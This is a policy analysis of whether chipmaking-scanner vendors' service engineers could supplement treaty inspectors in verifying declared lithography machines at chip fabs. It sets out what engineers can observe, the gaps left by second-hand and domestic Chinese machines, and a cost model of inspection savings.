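# Using Lithography Vendors' Service Engineers to Supplement Treaty Inspectors in Chip Fabs

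## What is being proposed, and what would a treaty have to check?

Lithography scanners print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and every factory that makes advanced chips (a "fab") depends on them. The vendor that builds a scanner usually also sends service engineers to install, maintain, and repair it at the customer's fab. Several groups of researchers have drafted or sketched treaties that would cap or track the production of chips for artificial intelligence. No such treaty exists yet, but a serious one would probably need inspectors inside fabs. Because service engineers already work there, their reports might be a cheap substitute for part of the inspectors' work.

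### How scanners work and who makes them

A scanner is a kind of projector that shrinks its image. Light picks up a pattern from a plate called a mask, lenses or mirrors reduce the image (usually fourfold), and the image falls on a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The scanner repeats the exposure until copies of the pattern cover the wafer. Other tools then etch the pattern into the material underneath and add new material, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for its next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so each wafer passes through scanners dozens of times.

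The smallest feature a scanner can print depends mostly on the light it uses. Its size is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to as much as 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres, with an NA of 0.33 on the standard models. With k₁ at 0.3, the smallest feature is about 43 nanometres for immersion DUV and about 12 nanometres for EUV.

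Immersion DUV can still produce chips close to the frontier. The chipmaker splits one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and exposes them in turn, which takes more machine time and creates more chances of misalignment. China cannot buy EUV machines, so this is its route to more advanced chips, and *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) calls for export controls that would close it off. A treaty that covered only EUV scanners would leave the same route open.

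Very few companies can build either kind. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes its path to that position as a 30-year race. ASML and Japan's Nikon both sell immersion scanners, Canon sells older types, and SMEE is China's contender. Other chipmaking tools also come from only a few countries. CSET's *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns* names the United States, the Netherlands and Japan as the three that control the choke points.

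This scarcity is the main reason a treaty would watch scanners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a fab would be too large and too complex, and they expect that to hold for some years. The other reason is arithmetic. As Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out, the number of lithography machines on a site puts a ceiling on what the site can make. Roughly:

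wafers per month ≤ (scanners × wafer passes per hour × working hours per month) / passes per finished wafer

To use round figures for illustration, ten EUV scanners that each handle 150 wafer passes an hour for 600 hours a month can process at most 45,000 wafers a month if the chip needs 20 EUV passes. At 60 large AI chips to a wafer, that is 2.7 million chips, including defective ones. An undeclared eleventh scanner could add as many as 270,000 chips a month, so miscounting by one machine matters.

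The ceiling covers every advanced chip the fab could make, not just AI chips, because the same production processes also make smartphone processors. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says the two kinds of chip are easy to tell apart, since AI chips have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But an inspector has to look at the chips or their designs to see the difference, because the scanner alone doesn't show which kind the fab is making.

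### What an inspectorate would have to establish

Suppose a state has joined the treaty and declared the model, serial number, site and intended use of each of its scanners. The inspectorate, the international body that checks compliance, must then confirm four things about each machine.

- **The scanner exists.** The serial number matches the declaration, and the machine is complete. A shell that stays on the floor for show after someone has carried off its working parts does not count.
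- **It stands where the state declared it.** An EUV scanner is about the size of a bus, and moving one means taking it apart and setting it up again. A confirmed location therefore stays good for a while.
- **Nobody has modified it.** Vendors sell upgrades that raise speed or precision, and a faster machine lifts the ceiling in the sum above. An operator could also interfere with whatever counter or sensor the inspectorate relies on.
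- **It runs as declared.** This covers the hours it works, the wafers it exposes and, if the treaty treats AI chips differently from others, the products it prints.

The last item takes the most labour. A scanner can pass every other check and print undeclared wafers later the same day, so an inspector learns little from a visit about the weeks between visits. The difficulty also depends on the rule being checked. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several that a treaty might adopt, including a maximum number of chips, a restriction to authorised designs, and a complete shutdown of particular fabs. To verify a shutdown, an inspectorate only has to show that the machines are idle, and satellite images or electricity readings can help. Verifying that a working fab prints only authorised designs requires knowing what is on the masks.

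The inspectorate does not have to prevent every modification to a scanner. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should show evidence of tampering, which is a lower bar than making tampering impossible. Ansari is writing about AI chips, but it seems reasonable to hold scanners to the same standard, so that an operator who alters one cannot hide it.

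All of this concerns machines that a state has declared. Finding an undeclared fab requires different tools. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguishes three ways of making AI chips in secret. A fab could declare its machines honestly but under-report what they produce. It could keep undeclared machines inside a declared building. Or a state could build a fab that it never declares. To find such a fab, Baker suggests using satellites and other national intelligence, monitoring what fab suppliers sell, and conducting challenge inspections, which are visits on demand to a suspicious site.

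This distinction seems to have mattered in nuclear inspections. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under full safeguards, whereas the early inspection system repeatedly missed facilities that states had kept secret. In three of the four countries where inspectors investigated secret nuclear sites, they learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. An engineer who services scanners at a declared fab could help detect under-reporting, and perhaps hidden machines in the same building, but would normally know nothing about a secret fab elsewhere in the country.

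### What published proposals say about fabs

Researchers have written much less about inspecting fabs than about inspecting data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and marked only three as including fab inspections. (They looked at technical feasibility alone and left commercial and sovereignty objections out.)

Baker's 2023 report has the most detailed list of checks. To catch under-reported output, he suggests fixing instruments to the chipmaking machines or their power supply, checking the fab's purchases of materials, and keeping a permanent watch at the gates for undeclared chip shipments. To catch undeclared machines, he suggests searching for them and checking the building's layout for hidden rooms. He also considers having inspectors examine the chipmaking machines directly to make sure they build required features into the chips,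 but warns that this might be much harder technically, disrupt production more, and raise greater concerns about secrets. Baker presents the scheme to show that verification could work, and says it is not a policy recommendation.

Wasil and colleagues give a shorter account, in which inspectors would identify a site's lithography machines to learn what class of chip it can make. They would use the machine count or the floor area to estimate its maximum output, and take sample chips partway through production to check for required features. Inspectors could also stay on site permanently. The paper foresees evasion by operators who conceal manufacturing capacity.

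In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose monitoring chip fabs with human inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. They think a verifier could have this running in less than a year, partly because fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. They estimate that tracking the supply chain, from raw materials to EUV machines, would take one to three years to set up.

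*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, mentions tracking EUV scanners as a way to identify every relevant fab, but refers readers elsewhere for the supply chain. It also says that states are reluctant to admit inspectors to sensitive sites because they may notice things they were not sent to see. Interviews with staff, it adds, work badly when the stakes are high, because a state that is cheating can keep witnesses away or employ only people it trusts. Service engineers might avoid part of the problem with interviews, because they are outsiders with a reason to be in the building.

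The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the closest of these texts to treaty language. Its Article VI requires monitoring of each AI chip from fabrication until it is installed in a declared facility. Any plant that the treaty body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Nobody may transfer equipment for making AI chips, even between members, without the consensus of the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. The draft leaves the methods for monitoring a fab to an annex that has not yet been written.

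None of these five works gives the vendor's service staff a role in its proposals for fabs, though a few passages come close. Wasil and colleagues count contractors among the people who might blow the whistle on undeclared operations, and a visiting engineer is arguably a contractor. Baker would monitor fab suppliers' sales and perhaps put cameras at the most centralised suppliers, which would involve the vendor's shipping records but not its engineers. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication, to make sure that none of them is helping a covert project. Some service engineers could be among those tracked.

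Outside the verification literature, commentators mostly treat the vendor as a gatekeeper. Two writers in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* proposed that ASML sell its best scanners only to organisations that develop AI safely and under democratic control. In *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, van Gerven (2026) replied that only international agreements could put meaningful guardrails on AI. Fedasiuk and Torres want to restrict ASML's servicing of the immersion machines already in Chinese fabs. This would conflict with using engineers as observers, since engineers whose government has called them home could not report on the fabs.

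### Two versions of the idea

In the supplement version, the inspectorate keeps its full schedule of visits and also receives reports from service engineers. An engineer might report that they worked on a scanner with a given serial number, in a given bay, on a given date, and found it in its declared configuration. The inspectorate uses these reports to decide where to inspect more closely.

In the replacement version, the inspectorate accepts some of the service engineers' reports in place of visits and sends fewer inspectors, which is the source of most of the savings.

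The versions differ most when the engineers fail to report. Suppose inspectors on a full schedule would catch 60% of violations, inspectors making half as many visits would catch 30%, and engineers, when they report, catch half of all violations independently of the inspectors. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

| Arrangement | Engineers report what they see | Engineers stay silent |
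| --- | --- | --- |
| Full inspection schedule, no engineers | 60% | 60% |
| Supplement: full schedule plus engineers | 80% | 60% |
| Replacement: half the visits plus engineers | 65% | 30% |

Replacing half the inspectors' visits with engineers' reports catches slightly more violations than the ordinary schedule if the engineers are willing to report, but only half as many if they stay silent. The inspectorate may not realise that engineers are withholding information, because it would also receive no reports of violations from a compliant fab. Adding engineers' reports to the ordinary schedule never catches less than the schedule alone, provided that inspectors don't relax when the reports look clean. However, this saves little unless better targeting lets the inspectorate cut visits later, which would turn it into replacement.

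### Who is independent of whom

The proposal involves four parties. The state signs the treaty and is responsible for what happens on its territory. The operator is the company that runs the fab. The vendor makes and services the scanners. The inspectorate works for the treaty's members collectively.

Harack and colleagues call the state that has to demonstrate compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. A fab's operator is on the Prover's side, since it depends on the state for its permits and may be acting on the state's orders. A vendor isn't necessarily on either side. It doesn't own the fab and isn't bound by the operator's production plans, but the operator is its customer. It may be a foreign company, as ASML is in Taiwan, or a domestic one, as SMEE is in China. Its engineers may be citizens of the country whose fab they would be reporting on.

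AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University analysis of past treaties, distinguishes inspections by an institution, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), from inspections by the parties themselves. It finds that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as parties inspecting each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want a combination, with a central technical body alongside parallel checks by the United States and China. These inspectors would give different weight to a report from an ASML engineer. The technical body might treat it as one source among many, while China might see it as only what a Dutch company chose to disclose. The IAEA faces a similar problem at nuclear plants, where it uses the operators' labour and equipment but must reach its own conclusions.

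## How often are vendor engineers in a fab, and what can they see?

The case for using service engineers assumes that they are in the fab nearly all the time. This is roughly true of fabs with many EUV scanners, where ASML keeps staff day and night. It is much less certain for the immersion DUV scanners in China, each of which may get specialist maintenance only about twice a year. Even an engineer who is always in the fab learns far more about the scanner than about the chips it prints.

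### How ASML looks after a scanner

ASML's support staff work on a scanner from the day it arrives. *Technical Support Engineer*, an ASML advert for a job in Phoenix, lists their duties as installing the machine, qualifying it (showing that it meets its specification), maintaining and repairing it, and sharing know-how with the customer.

A travelling crew usually installs the machines, and the fab's frontline (or "first-line") team takes over once the crew leaves. According to ASML's *Become a customer support engineer*, frontline engineers work for one fab, while others travel the world to install machines, move them, or fix ones that have stopped working. ASML tells applicants for one EUV job to expect to spend more than half their time in the clean room, under the customer's rules of conduct, with little travel after training. Another ASML posting for an EUV job describes a 24-hour team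 that rotates between 12-hour day and night shifts.

Vendor engineers know their machines very well. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a support engineer trains for close to a year, at centres in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine unsupervised. It mentions one engineer who caught a coming failure by feeling a slight warp in a cooling hose.

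Second-line engineers handle what the first line cannot fix. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a working day for one of them, Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines in Chandler, Arizona. At 7 a.m. he reads the "pass-down", a report on the customer's problems over the last 12 hours and the night team's response. By 8 a.m. he is preparing for a customer meeting. If a scanner goes down, first-line engineers work on it in the fab while he studies its data remotely. He specialises in positioning, which covers the moving stages that carry the wafer and the mask. The local teams solve about 95% of problems, and he takes the rest to ASML's regional support network.

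The engineers' written records might be more useful to an inspectorate than their memories. ASML's *EUV Technical Support Engineer* mentions shift pass-downs, service orders, system health reports and monthly reports. Engineers write these at the time, for commercial reasons, without knowing which dates an inspector will later ask about. That makes it harder, though not impossible, to fake a consistent history.

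Alameda also schedules planned maintenance, which he has to fit around production, and watches dashboards that predict failures. A stopped machine can cost the customer thousands of euros a minute, so ASML keeps spare parts close to its customers and fills more than 99% of requests within 24 hours. There is therefore probably a dated order for every ASML part that goes into a scanner.

Upgrades matter more to a treaty than repairs do, because they change how much a fab can make. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 explains that the company finished upgrading some EUV machines in customers' fabs to 220 wafers an hour that year, which is 37% faster than the previous model. In the earlier example of ten scanners, going from 150 wafer passes an hour to 220 raises the maximum output from 45,000 wafers a month to 66,000 without adding machines. An inspector who only counted scanners would miss this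 increase, but the engineers who did the upgrade would know which machine was upgraded and when.

ASML also sells a relocation service that includes planning, tooling and its own installation engineers. A customer probably could not move an EUV scanner, which weighs 180 tons, without those engineers.

### Is someone there all the time?

ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees. Gilli and colleagues describe them as 10,000 engineers embedded in customers' fabs, but ASML's figure covers all its support staff, including applications specialists, who help customers tune their production. The figure is also a worldwide total, so it does not show how many people work in any one country or fab.

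Keeping one post filled around the clock takes between four and five people, allowing for holidays. Even if all 10,000 worked shifts in fabs, only 2,000 to 2,400 would be on duty at any moment. ASML has thousands of machines in the field, so there is probably less than one engineer on duty per scanner on average. EUV sites must get more than their share, since their machines are newer and need more attention. ASML said in June 2026 that EUV machines require ongoing maintenance by its employees, according to Techzine.

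An engineer in the fab also isn't always at a scanner. The customer decides when ASML may take a scanner out of production, and Alameda asks for extra time on a machine only when he can justify it. This complicates verification, because engineers mostly work on a scanner when it isn't printing chips. They see the machine's condition directly but learn about its production from the data.

### Immersion scanners in China

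Fedasiuk and Torres, writing for the American Enterprise Institute in April 2026, say that China's immersion machines undergo specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML often does the work on site. Their only source for this is *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS in turn credits a single unnamed expert on semiconductor manufacturing. Both publications argue for cutting off the servicing, and a short interval makes a cutoff look more effective. The six-month figure may well be right, but it is weak evidence for planning inspections.

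Suppose it is right, and each visit takes three days. An engineer would then be at any given scanner for six days a year, or less than 2% of the time. Engineers would be in the fab more often than that. If it had 30 immersion scanners and staggered the visits, it would receive 60 a year, more than one a week, and breakdowns would add to that. So engineers could visit a large Chinese fab regularly and still go months without visiting a given machine.

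Export rules could further reduce vendor engineers' presence in Chinese fabs. Current rules let ASML do basic maintenance in China but restrict upgrades that would materially improve performance. The US government has also prepared tougher rules against the servicing it still permits, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Fudzilla, although a trade truce left it unclear whether they will take effect.

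There seems to be little public information on how Nikon and Canon staff their service operations. Nikon matters more than Canon for a treaty because it makes immersion scanners. In *Can China build its own ASML?*, an executive who supplies major Chinese chipmakers told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that most production lines there still use ASML or Nikon machines. An inspectorate would have to ask both Nikon and Canon how often their engineers visit fabs, rather than assume that they follow ASML's practices.

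### What each source would show

An inspectorate could get three kinds of evidence through a vendor: what engineers see, what they write in service logs, and telemetry, the operating data that a scanner sends to its vendor. An ASML scanner has more than 100,000 sensors and actuators, and ASML (2026) describes using AI to search terabytes of machine data, including error logs and service records, for the causes of faults. It is unclear from these descriptions how much of the data leaves the customer's network.

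A scanner's serial number is the easiest fact for a vendor engineer to confirm. The engineer can read it off the machine, and a service order has to identify the machine somehow. Someone could swap nameplates between machines, but an engineer who had worked on the same scanner for a year would have a good chance of noticing a different machine.

**Location** is almost as easy to confirm on the day of a visit, since the engineer is standing next to the machine. Telemetry is weaker evidence, because an operator could route data from another building through the declared one. The operator is unlikely to move an EUV scanner between visits, but an immersion scanner is smaller, and six months is long enough to move one.

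How well a vendor knows a machine's **configuration** depends on who changed it. ASML knows about its own upgrades, and in some places it watches for others. Its advert for a *Technical Support Engineer EUV* at TSMC's fab in Arizona lists monitoring the scanner's software configuration and compliance as part of the job. Hardware that someone else has fitted is harder to judge. Even experts find it difficult to tell a like-for-like replacement from an upgrade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*.

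**Exposure counts** come from the machine's own records. The total only goes up, like a car's odometer, so an engineer who reads it in January and again in July can tell how many exposures happened in between without being there constantly. Much of the idea would therefore still work for China's immersion machines, provided that nobody can reset the counter.

Wear on the machine's parts gives a rough check on the count. Hiding 1,000 finished wafers (60,000 chips, in the earlier example) would mean hiding 20,000 wafer passes, or 91 hours of machine time at 220 passes an hour. ASML's latest commercial light sources fire 60,000 times a second, so 91 hours could mean nearly 20 billion pulses. Parts that age with use would wear out sooner than expected from the declared production. An engineer might notice this, although the operator could always blame test wafers or a bad batch of parts.

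Inspectors would also need telemetry to measure **idle time**. Service logs record when a scanner was down for repair, but a working scanner may generate no service calls, whether it is idle or printing undeclared wafers.

**Missing modules** should be obvious to an engineer who opens the right part of the machine. The one claim of this kind comes from Brandon Weichert, an editor at The National Interest, who wrote on X that ASML technicians called to repair a DUV machine in China found that the customer had broken it by taking it apart and trying to put it back together. Asia Times repeated the story, but the only evidence for it is Weichert's word. Scanners that a fab has retired or a treaty has shut down are the most likely to lose parts, but engineers are also the least likely to open them, because nobody calls for service.

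The table sets these judgements side by side. It is partly inference, from the work that engineers do and the records they keep.

| Fact to verify | Engineer at the machine | Service log | Telemetry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serial number | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the data are genuine |
| Location | Yes, on that day | Yes, for the dates of visits | Weak evidence |
| Configuration | Mostly, but subtle hardware changes may escape notice | The vendor's own changes only | Software well, hardware less well |
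| Exposure counts | Only by reading the machine's records | Perhaps a total at each service | Yes, the best source |
| Idle time | Only during the visit | Repairs, but not lack of work | Yes |
| Missing modules | Yes, in the parts they open | Indirectly, through parts orders | Faults or silence, either of which has innocent causes |
| Pattern on the mask | Rarely | No | Hints at most |
| Chip's purpose and customer | Rarely | No | No |

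### What stays hidden

A scanner needs the mask, the dose of light, the focus and the positions on the wafer, but no description of the chip it is printing. The mask belongs to the customer or the customer's client, and an engineer can repair the stage that carries it without seeing the design.

The scanner's settings also reveal little about what a chip is for. A standard scanner exposes a field of up to 26 by 33 millimetres. One large AI chip can nearly fill that field, but so can a grid of smartphone processors. High-bandwidth memory makes a finished AI chip easy to recognise, but it joins the processor only during packaging, after the wafer has left the scanners for the last time and often in another building. An engineer may hear gossip, or guess from the fab's known customers what it is making. That would be a reason to send an inspector, but it isn't evidence of what a given wafer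 was for.

Other vendor employees may know more than service engineers. ASML sells software that adjusts mask designs so that they print correctly, and its applications specialists help customers with their production settings. Some of these employees might see parts of a pattern. Chipmakers would also fear reports from them the most, and asking them to share what they know under a treaty would be quite different from asking a service engineer to confirm that a scanner is still in the same place.

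So the vendor can supply a good part of the evidence an inspectorate needs if the treaty caps the total output of advanced wafers, but much less if the treaty restricts only AI chips.

### Scanners that no vendor engineer visits

All of this assumes that the vendor services the machine, but sometimes the owner does. ASML runs training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan where customers' engineers learn to troubleshoot and maintain its products, and a chipmaker that disliked being watched could make more use of the centres.

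Third parties also do some of the work. Leading Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, have bought wafer stages, optical parts and sensors on secondary markets and had independent engineers install them, some of them former lithography specialists, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware. This seems to conflict with CNAS's claim that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance its immersion machines require. The upgrades improve alignment and output, so an inspectorate would want to know about them. ASML's engineers might notice the new parts at the next service, but ASML would have no record of the installation itself.

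Second-hand machines are another gap. About 95% of the systems that ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and many have changed hands. ASML handles part of this trade itself and can track those machines fairly easily. ASML (2026) reports selling 17 used lithography systems in the first half of the year. Other machines are sold through brokers and auctions, and the vendor may lose track of them if the buyer never asks for service. Most of these machines are too old to make advanced chips, so the concern is mainly used immersion scanners and spare parts.

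China also makes its own scanners. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, identifies the producer as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company that has absorbed teams from SMEE and another lithography firm, Yuliangsheng. The company planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC and two other large chipmakers. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's.

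For now this gap is small. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five machines a year with ASML's 130, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese buyers took about 90 of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024 alone. But the gap will grow, and a state planning to break a treaty would presumably put its domestic machines where it least wanted visitors. The engineers who service those machines might not be outsiders, since Huawei, which sells AI chips, is funding China's scanner makers and pushing their tools into fabs, according to The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

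### The Chinese EUV prototype

The clearest example of a machine no vendor has access to is in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) describes an EUV prototype that a team of former ASML engineers completed in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made working chips when the article was published. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The account relies mainly on two anonymous sources.

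Progress since then looks slow. James found in August 2026 that the prototype still had not produced any chips. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed its own 15-watt EUV light source, which Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put three to five years from mass production. ASML's customers began volume production at 250 watts. ASML took eight years to reach that point from its first one-watt prototype system, though a follower that knows it can be done may need less time.

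Service engineers in declared fabs probably could not have exposed the project. The builders salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. Reuters also found older ASML equipment on sale at Chinese auctions as late as October 2025. An engineer might have reported parts missing from a scanner under regular service, but a machine sold at auction may have no engineer servicing it. Inside the laboratory, recruits used false names and matching identity cards. ASML also could not have reliably told an inspectorate where its former staff had gone, because European privacy law limits how far it can track them.

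## How much inspection effort could their reports save?

In the simple model below, engineers' reports would cut inspectors' work by about 1% to 29%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how often an engineer who notices a violation would report it truthfully. The reports may be more valuable to an inspectorate that keeps all its visits and uses the reports to choose which machines to inspect. The model covers only declared scanners that vendors service, so it doesn't apply to machines like the Shenzhen prototype.

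### How many machines there are

ASML counts 314 EUV scanners in operation worldwide and 26 that have been retired, none of them in China. These figures come from an internal presentation that Bloomberg described, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. ASML was responding to suspicion in Washington that one of its EUV machines had reached China, so it had a reason to sound certain. But it is also best placed to make the count, since it says its EUV scanners report to it continuously.

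The immersion DUV scanners in China are harder to count. *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives an estimate of about 343 ASML machines in early 2026. About 270 are one model, the NXT:1980i, and only 28 are the more advanced NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The estimate adds up imports over the years, so some of the machines may no longer run. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs. A range of 300 to 350 seems reasonable.

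Together that makes about 650 machines. This leaves out Nikon's scanners and all immersion scanners outside China, which a real treaty would probably have to cover too. The total will also go out of date quickly, because ASML makes about 130 immersion systems a year.

### What an inspector-day costs

The best available price for a day of inspection comes from nuclear safeguards. In 2023 the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications and had a regular safeguards budget of €162 million. That is about €11,300 per field day, or €13,300 counting the €28 million of extra-budgetary money. Figures for 2018 in an IAEA booklet (2020) work out at about €10,200 per day, so 2023 doesn't seem to have been unusual.

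This average includes the cost of laboratories, satellite images and analysts at headquarters, so cancelling one day in the field would save much less. According to the booklet, there are around 275 inspectors, so each spends roughly 50 days a year in the field. If we assume an inspector costs €200,000 a year including travel, cancelling a field day would save about €4,000.

| Input | Value | Basis |
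| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanners | 650 | ASML's EUV count plus estimated imports of immersion scanners to China |
| Fabs | 50 | Assumption: 20 with EUV, 30 Chinese fabs with immersion scanners only |
| Inspection rounds | 4 a year | Assumption |
| Effort per machine inspected | 1 inspector-day, including travel and paperwork | Assumption |
| Average cost of an inspector-day | €11,300 | IAEA figures for 2023 |
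| Avoidable cost of an inspector-day | €4,000 | IAEA staffing in 2018 and an assumed €200,000 per inspector |

If the treaty required a 90% chance of catching a single violating machine in each round, inspectors working without help would have to examine 585 of the 650 machines every quarter. This would take 2,340 inspector-days a year and cost about €26 million at the average rate. The 200 visits would be far fewer than the nearly 3,000 verifications that the IAEA carried out in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But each visit would take about 12 inspector-days (three inspectors for four days), compared with an IAEA average of 4.6.

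The model treats inspection effort as proportional to the number of machines. This is crude, but nuclear inspections have worked in much the same way. *Analysis of the IAEA's Approach to Allocation of Safeguards Resources* (Robertson, 2016) found that safeguards costs and inspection days both rose almost linearly with the size of a state's nuclear industry.

### Adding the engineers

Three probabilities determine how much of this work the engineers could take over:

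- **P** is the required chance of detecting one violating machine.
- **e** is the chance that an engineer notices the violation.
- **c** is the chance that an engineer who notices it reports it truthfully.

If inspectors choose machines at random, the operator can't predict the choice, and inspecting a machine always reveals any violation on it, then the inspectors' chance of catching a violation on a given machine equals the share of machines they inspect, s.

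A violation escapes only if the inspectors skip the machine and no truthful report arrives. If the two are independent, the chance of this is (1 − s) × (1 − c × e). The treaty allows it to be at most 1 − P, so the inspectors must cover:

s = 1 − (1 − P) / (1 − c × e)

With P at 0.9 and e at 0.8, the results are as follows.

| c | Machines to inspect | Effort saved | Inspector-days saved a year | Value at €11,300 a day | Value at €4,000 a day |
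| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 89% | 1% | 23 | €0.3 million | €0.1 million |
| 0.5 | 83% | 7% | 173 | €2.0 million | €0.7 million |
| 0.9 | 64% | 29% | 669 | €7.6 million | €2.7 million |
| 1.0 | 50% | 44% | 1,040 | €11.8 million | €4.2 million |

Even perfectly honest engineers leave the inspectors with half the machines, because one violation in five escapes the engineers' notice.

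### Why so much depends on honesty

At c = 0.5, engineers would report 40% of all violations but save less than 40% of the inspection work, because the inspectorate may miss only 10% of violations in total. Inspectors would still have to catch five-sixths of the 60% that engineers leave unreported. Since they don't know in advance where those violations are, they would have to inspect five-sixths of the machines.

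The formula can be rearranged to give the saving directly:

share of effort saved = (1 − P) / P × (c × e) / (1 − c × e)

The last fraction is the odds that a violation gets reported, and odds rise steeply as a probability approaches one. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.5 saves about 6% more of the inspectors' effort, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 saves another 21%. So moderately honest engineers save very little, and most of the benefit comes from engineers who almost always report what they notice.

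The required chance of detection matters just as much. Engineers with c at 0.5 would save two-thirds of the inspectors' work if the treaty required catching half of violations, but less than 1% if it required catching 99%. If even a single extra EUV scanner is a concern, the treaty is likely to require a high chance of detection, and engineers' reports would then replace few inspections.

An e of 0.8 is also optimistic for the machines in China. If an immersion scanner gets specialised maintenance only every six months, an engineer sees it in about half of the quarterly rounds, which lowers e to about 0.4. With c at 0.9, the saving on those machines is 6%, and the saving across the whole fleet falls from 29% to about 17%. An engineer could still find the violation at the next service, but that might be months later. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would end servicing of these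 machines. If it passed and ASML complied, e for its engineers in China would be close to zero.

Assuming that inspections are perfect understates the engineers' value. If an inspection caught only 80% of violations, inspectors could examine every machine in every round and still fall short of the 90% target. With engineers at c = 0.9, inspectors could meet the target by covering about 80% of machines. But this works only if engineers notice things that inspectors miss, and both might well miss a subtle hardware change.

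### When the state organises the violation

An engineer's willingness to report probably depends on who is breaking the rules, though c has so far been a fixed number. An operator who cheats without its government's knowledge can threaten to complain to the vendor, but a government that organises the cheating can also threaten the engineer's visa, job or family. The government's pressure would be strongest on engineers who service the machines that the treaty exists to catch.

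Suppose engineers report 90% of the problems they notice when the state isn't involved, but only 10% when it is. An inspectorate that had measured only the first rate would cut its coverage to 64% of machines, believing it still had a 90% chance of detection. Its real chance of detecting a violation organised by the state would be 67%, so its risk of missing one would be 33%, more than triple the 10% it expected.

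The inspectorate could not detect this from the engineers' record. It can estimate c by comparing the engineers' reports with what inspectors find on the same machines, but in normal years nearly all the problems in that sample will be minor ones that an engineer has little reason to hide, such as a late declaration or an unrecorded upgrade.

Using an average doesn't help much either. If half of violations involved the state, the average c would be 0.5, and the inspectorate would cover 83% of machines. It would catch 95% of violations that didn't involve the state and 85% of those the state organised. To catch 90% of state-organised violations, it has to plan for c = 0.1, which saves 1% of the work. It is sensible to plan with the value of c for the violation that the treaty's members fear most, but that value is the hardest to measure.

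The state may also be able to choose where to cheat. If it knows which engineers are compliant, or which scanners ASML seldom visits, it can put the undeclared work there. Both c and e would then be lower for the violating machine than for the average one. Inspectors who pick machines at random avoid this problem because the state can't predict which ones they will skip.

### What the reports themselves cost

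The savings in the table are gross. Against them the inspectorate has to set the cost of running the scheme. All the figures here are assumptions, for 1,000 participating engineers, or 20 per fab:

- A day's **training** each year, at €800 per engineer, costs €0.8 million.
- A **secure reporting** channel, with staff to read what comes in, costs €0.5 million.
- **Audits** of the engineers' reports take 100 inspector-days, or €0.4 million at the avoidable rate.
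- **Compensation** of €1,000 per engineer, for time spent on reports, costs €1.0 million.

The total is €2.7 million a year. At the avoidable cost of an inspector-day, the scheme loses about €2 million a year if c is 0.5 and breaks even if c is 0.9. At the average cost, it still loses about €1.5 million a year if c is 0.5, but gains about €4 million if c is 0.9.

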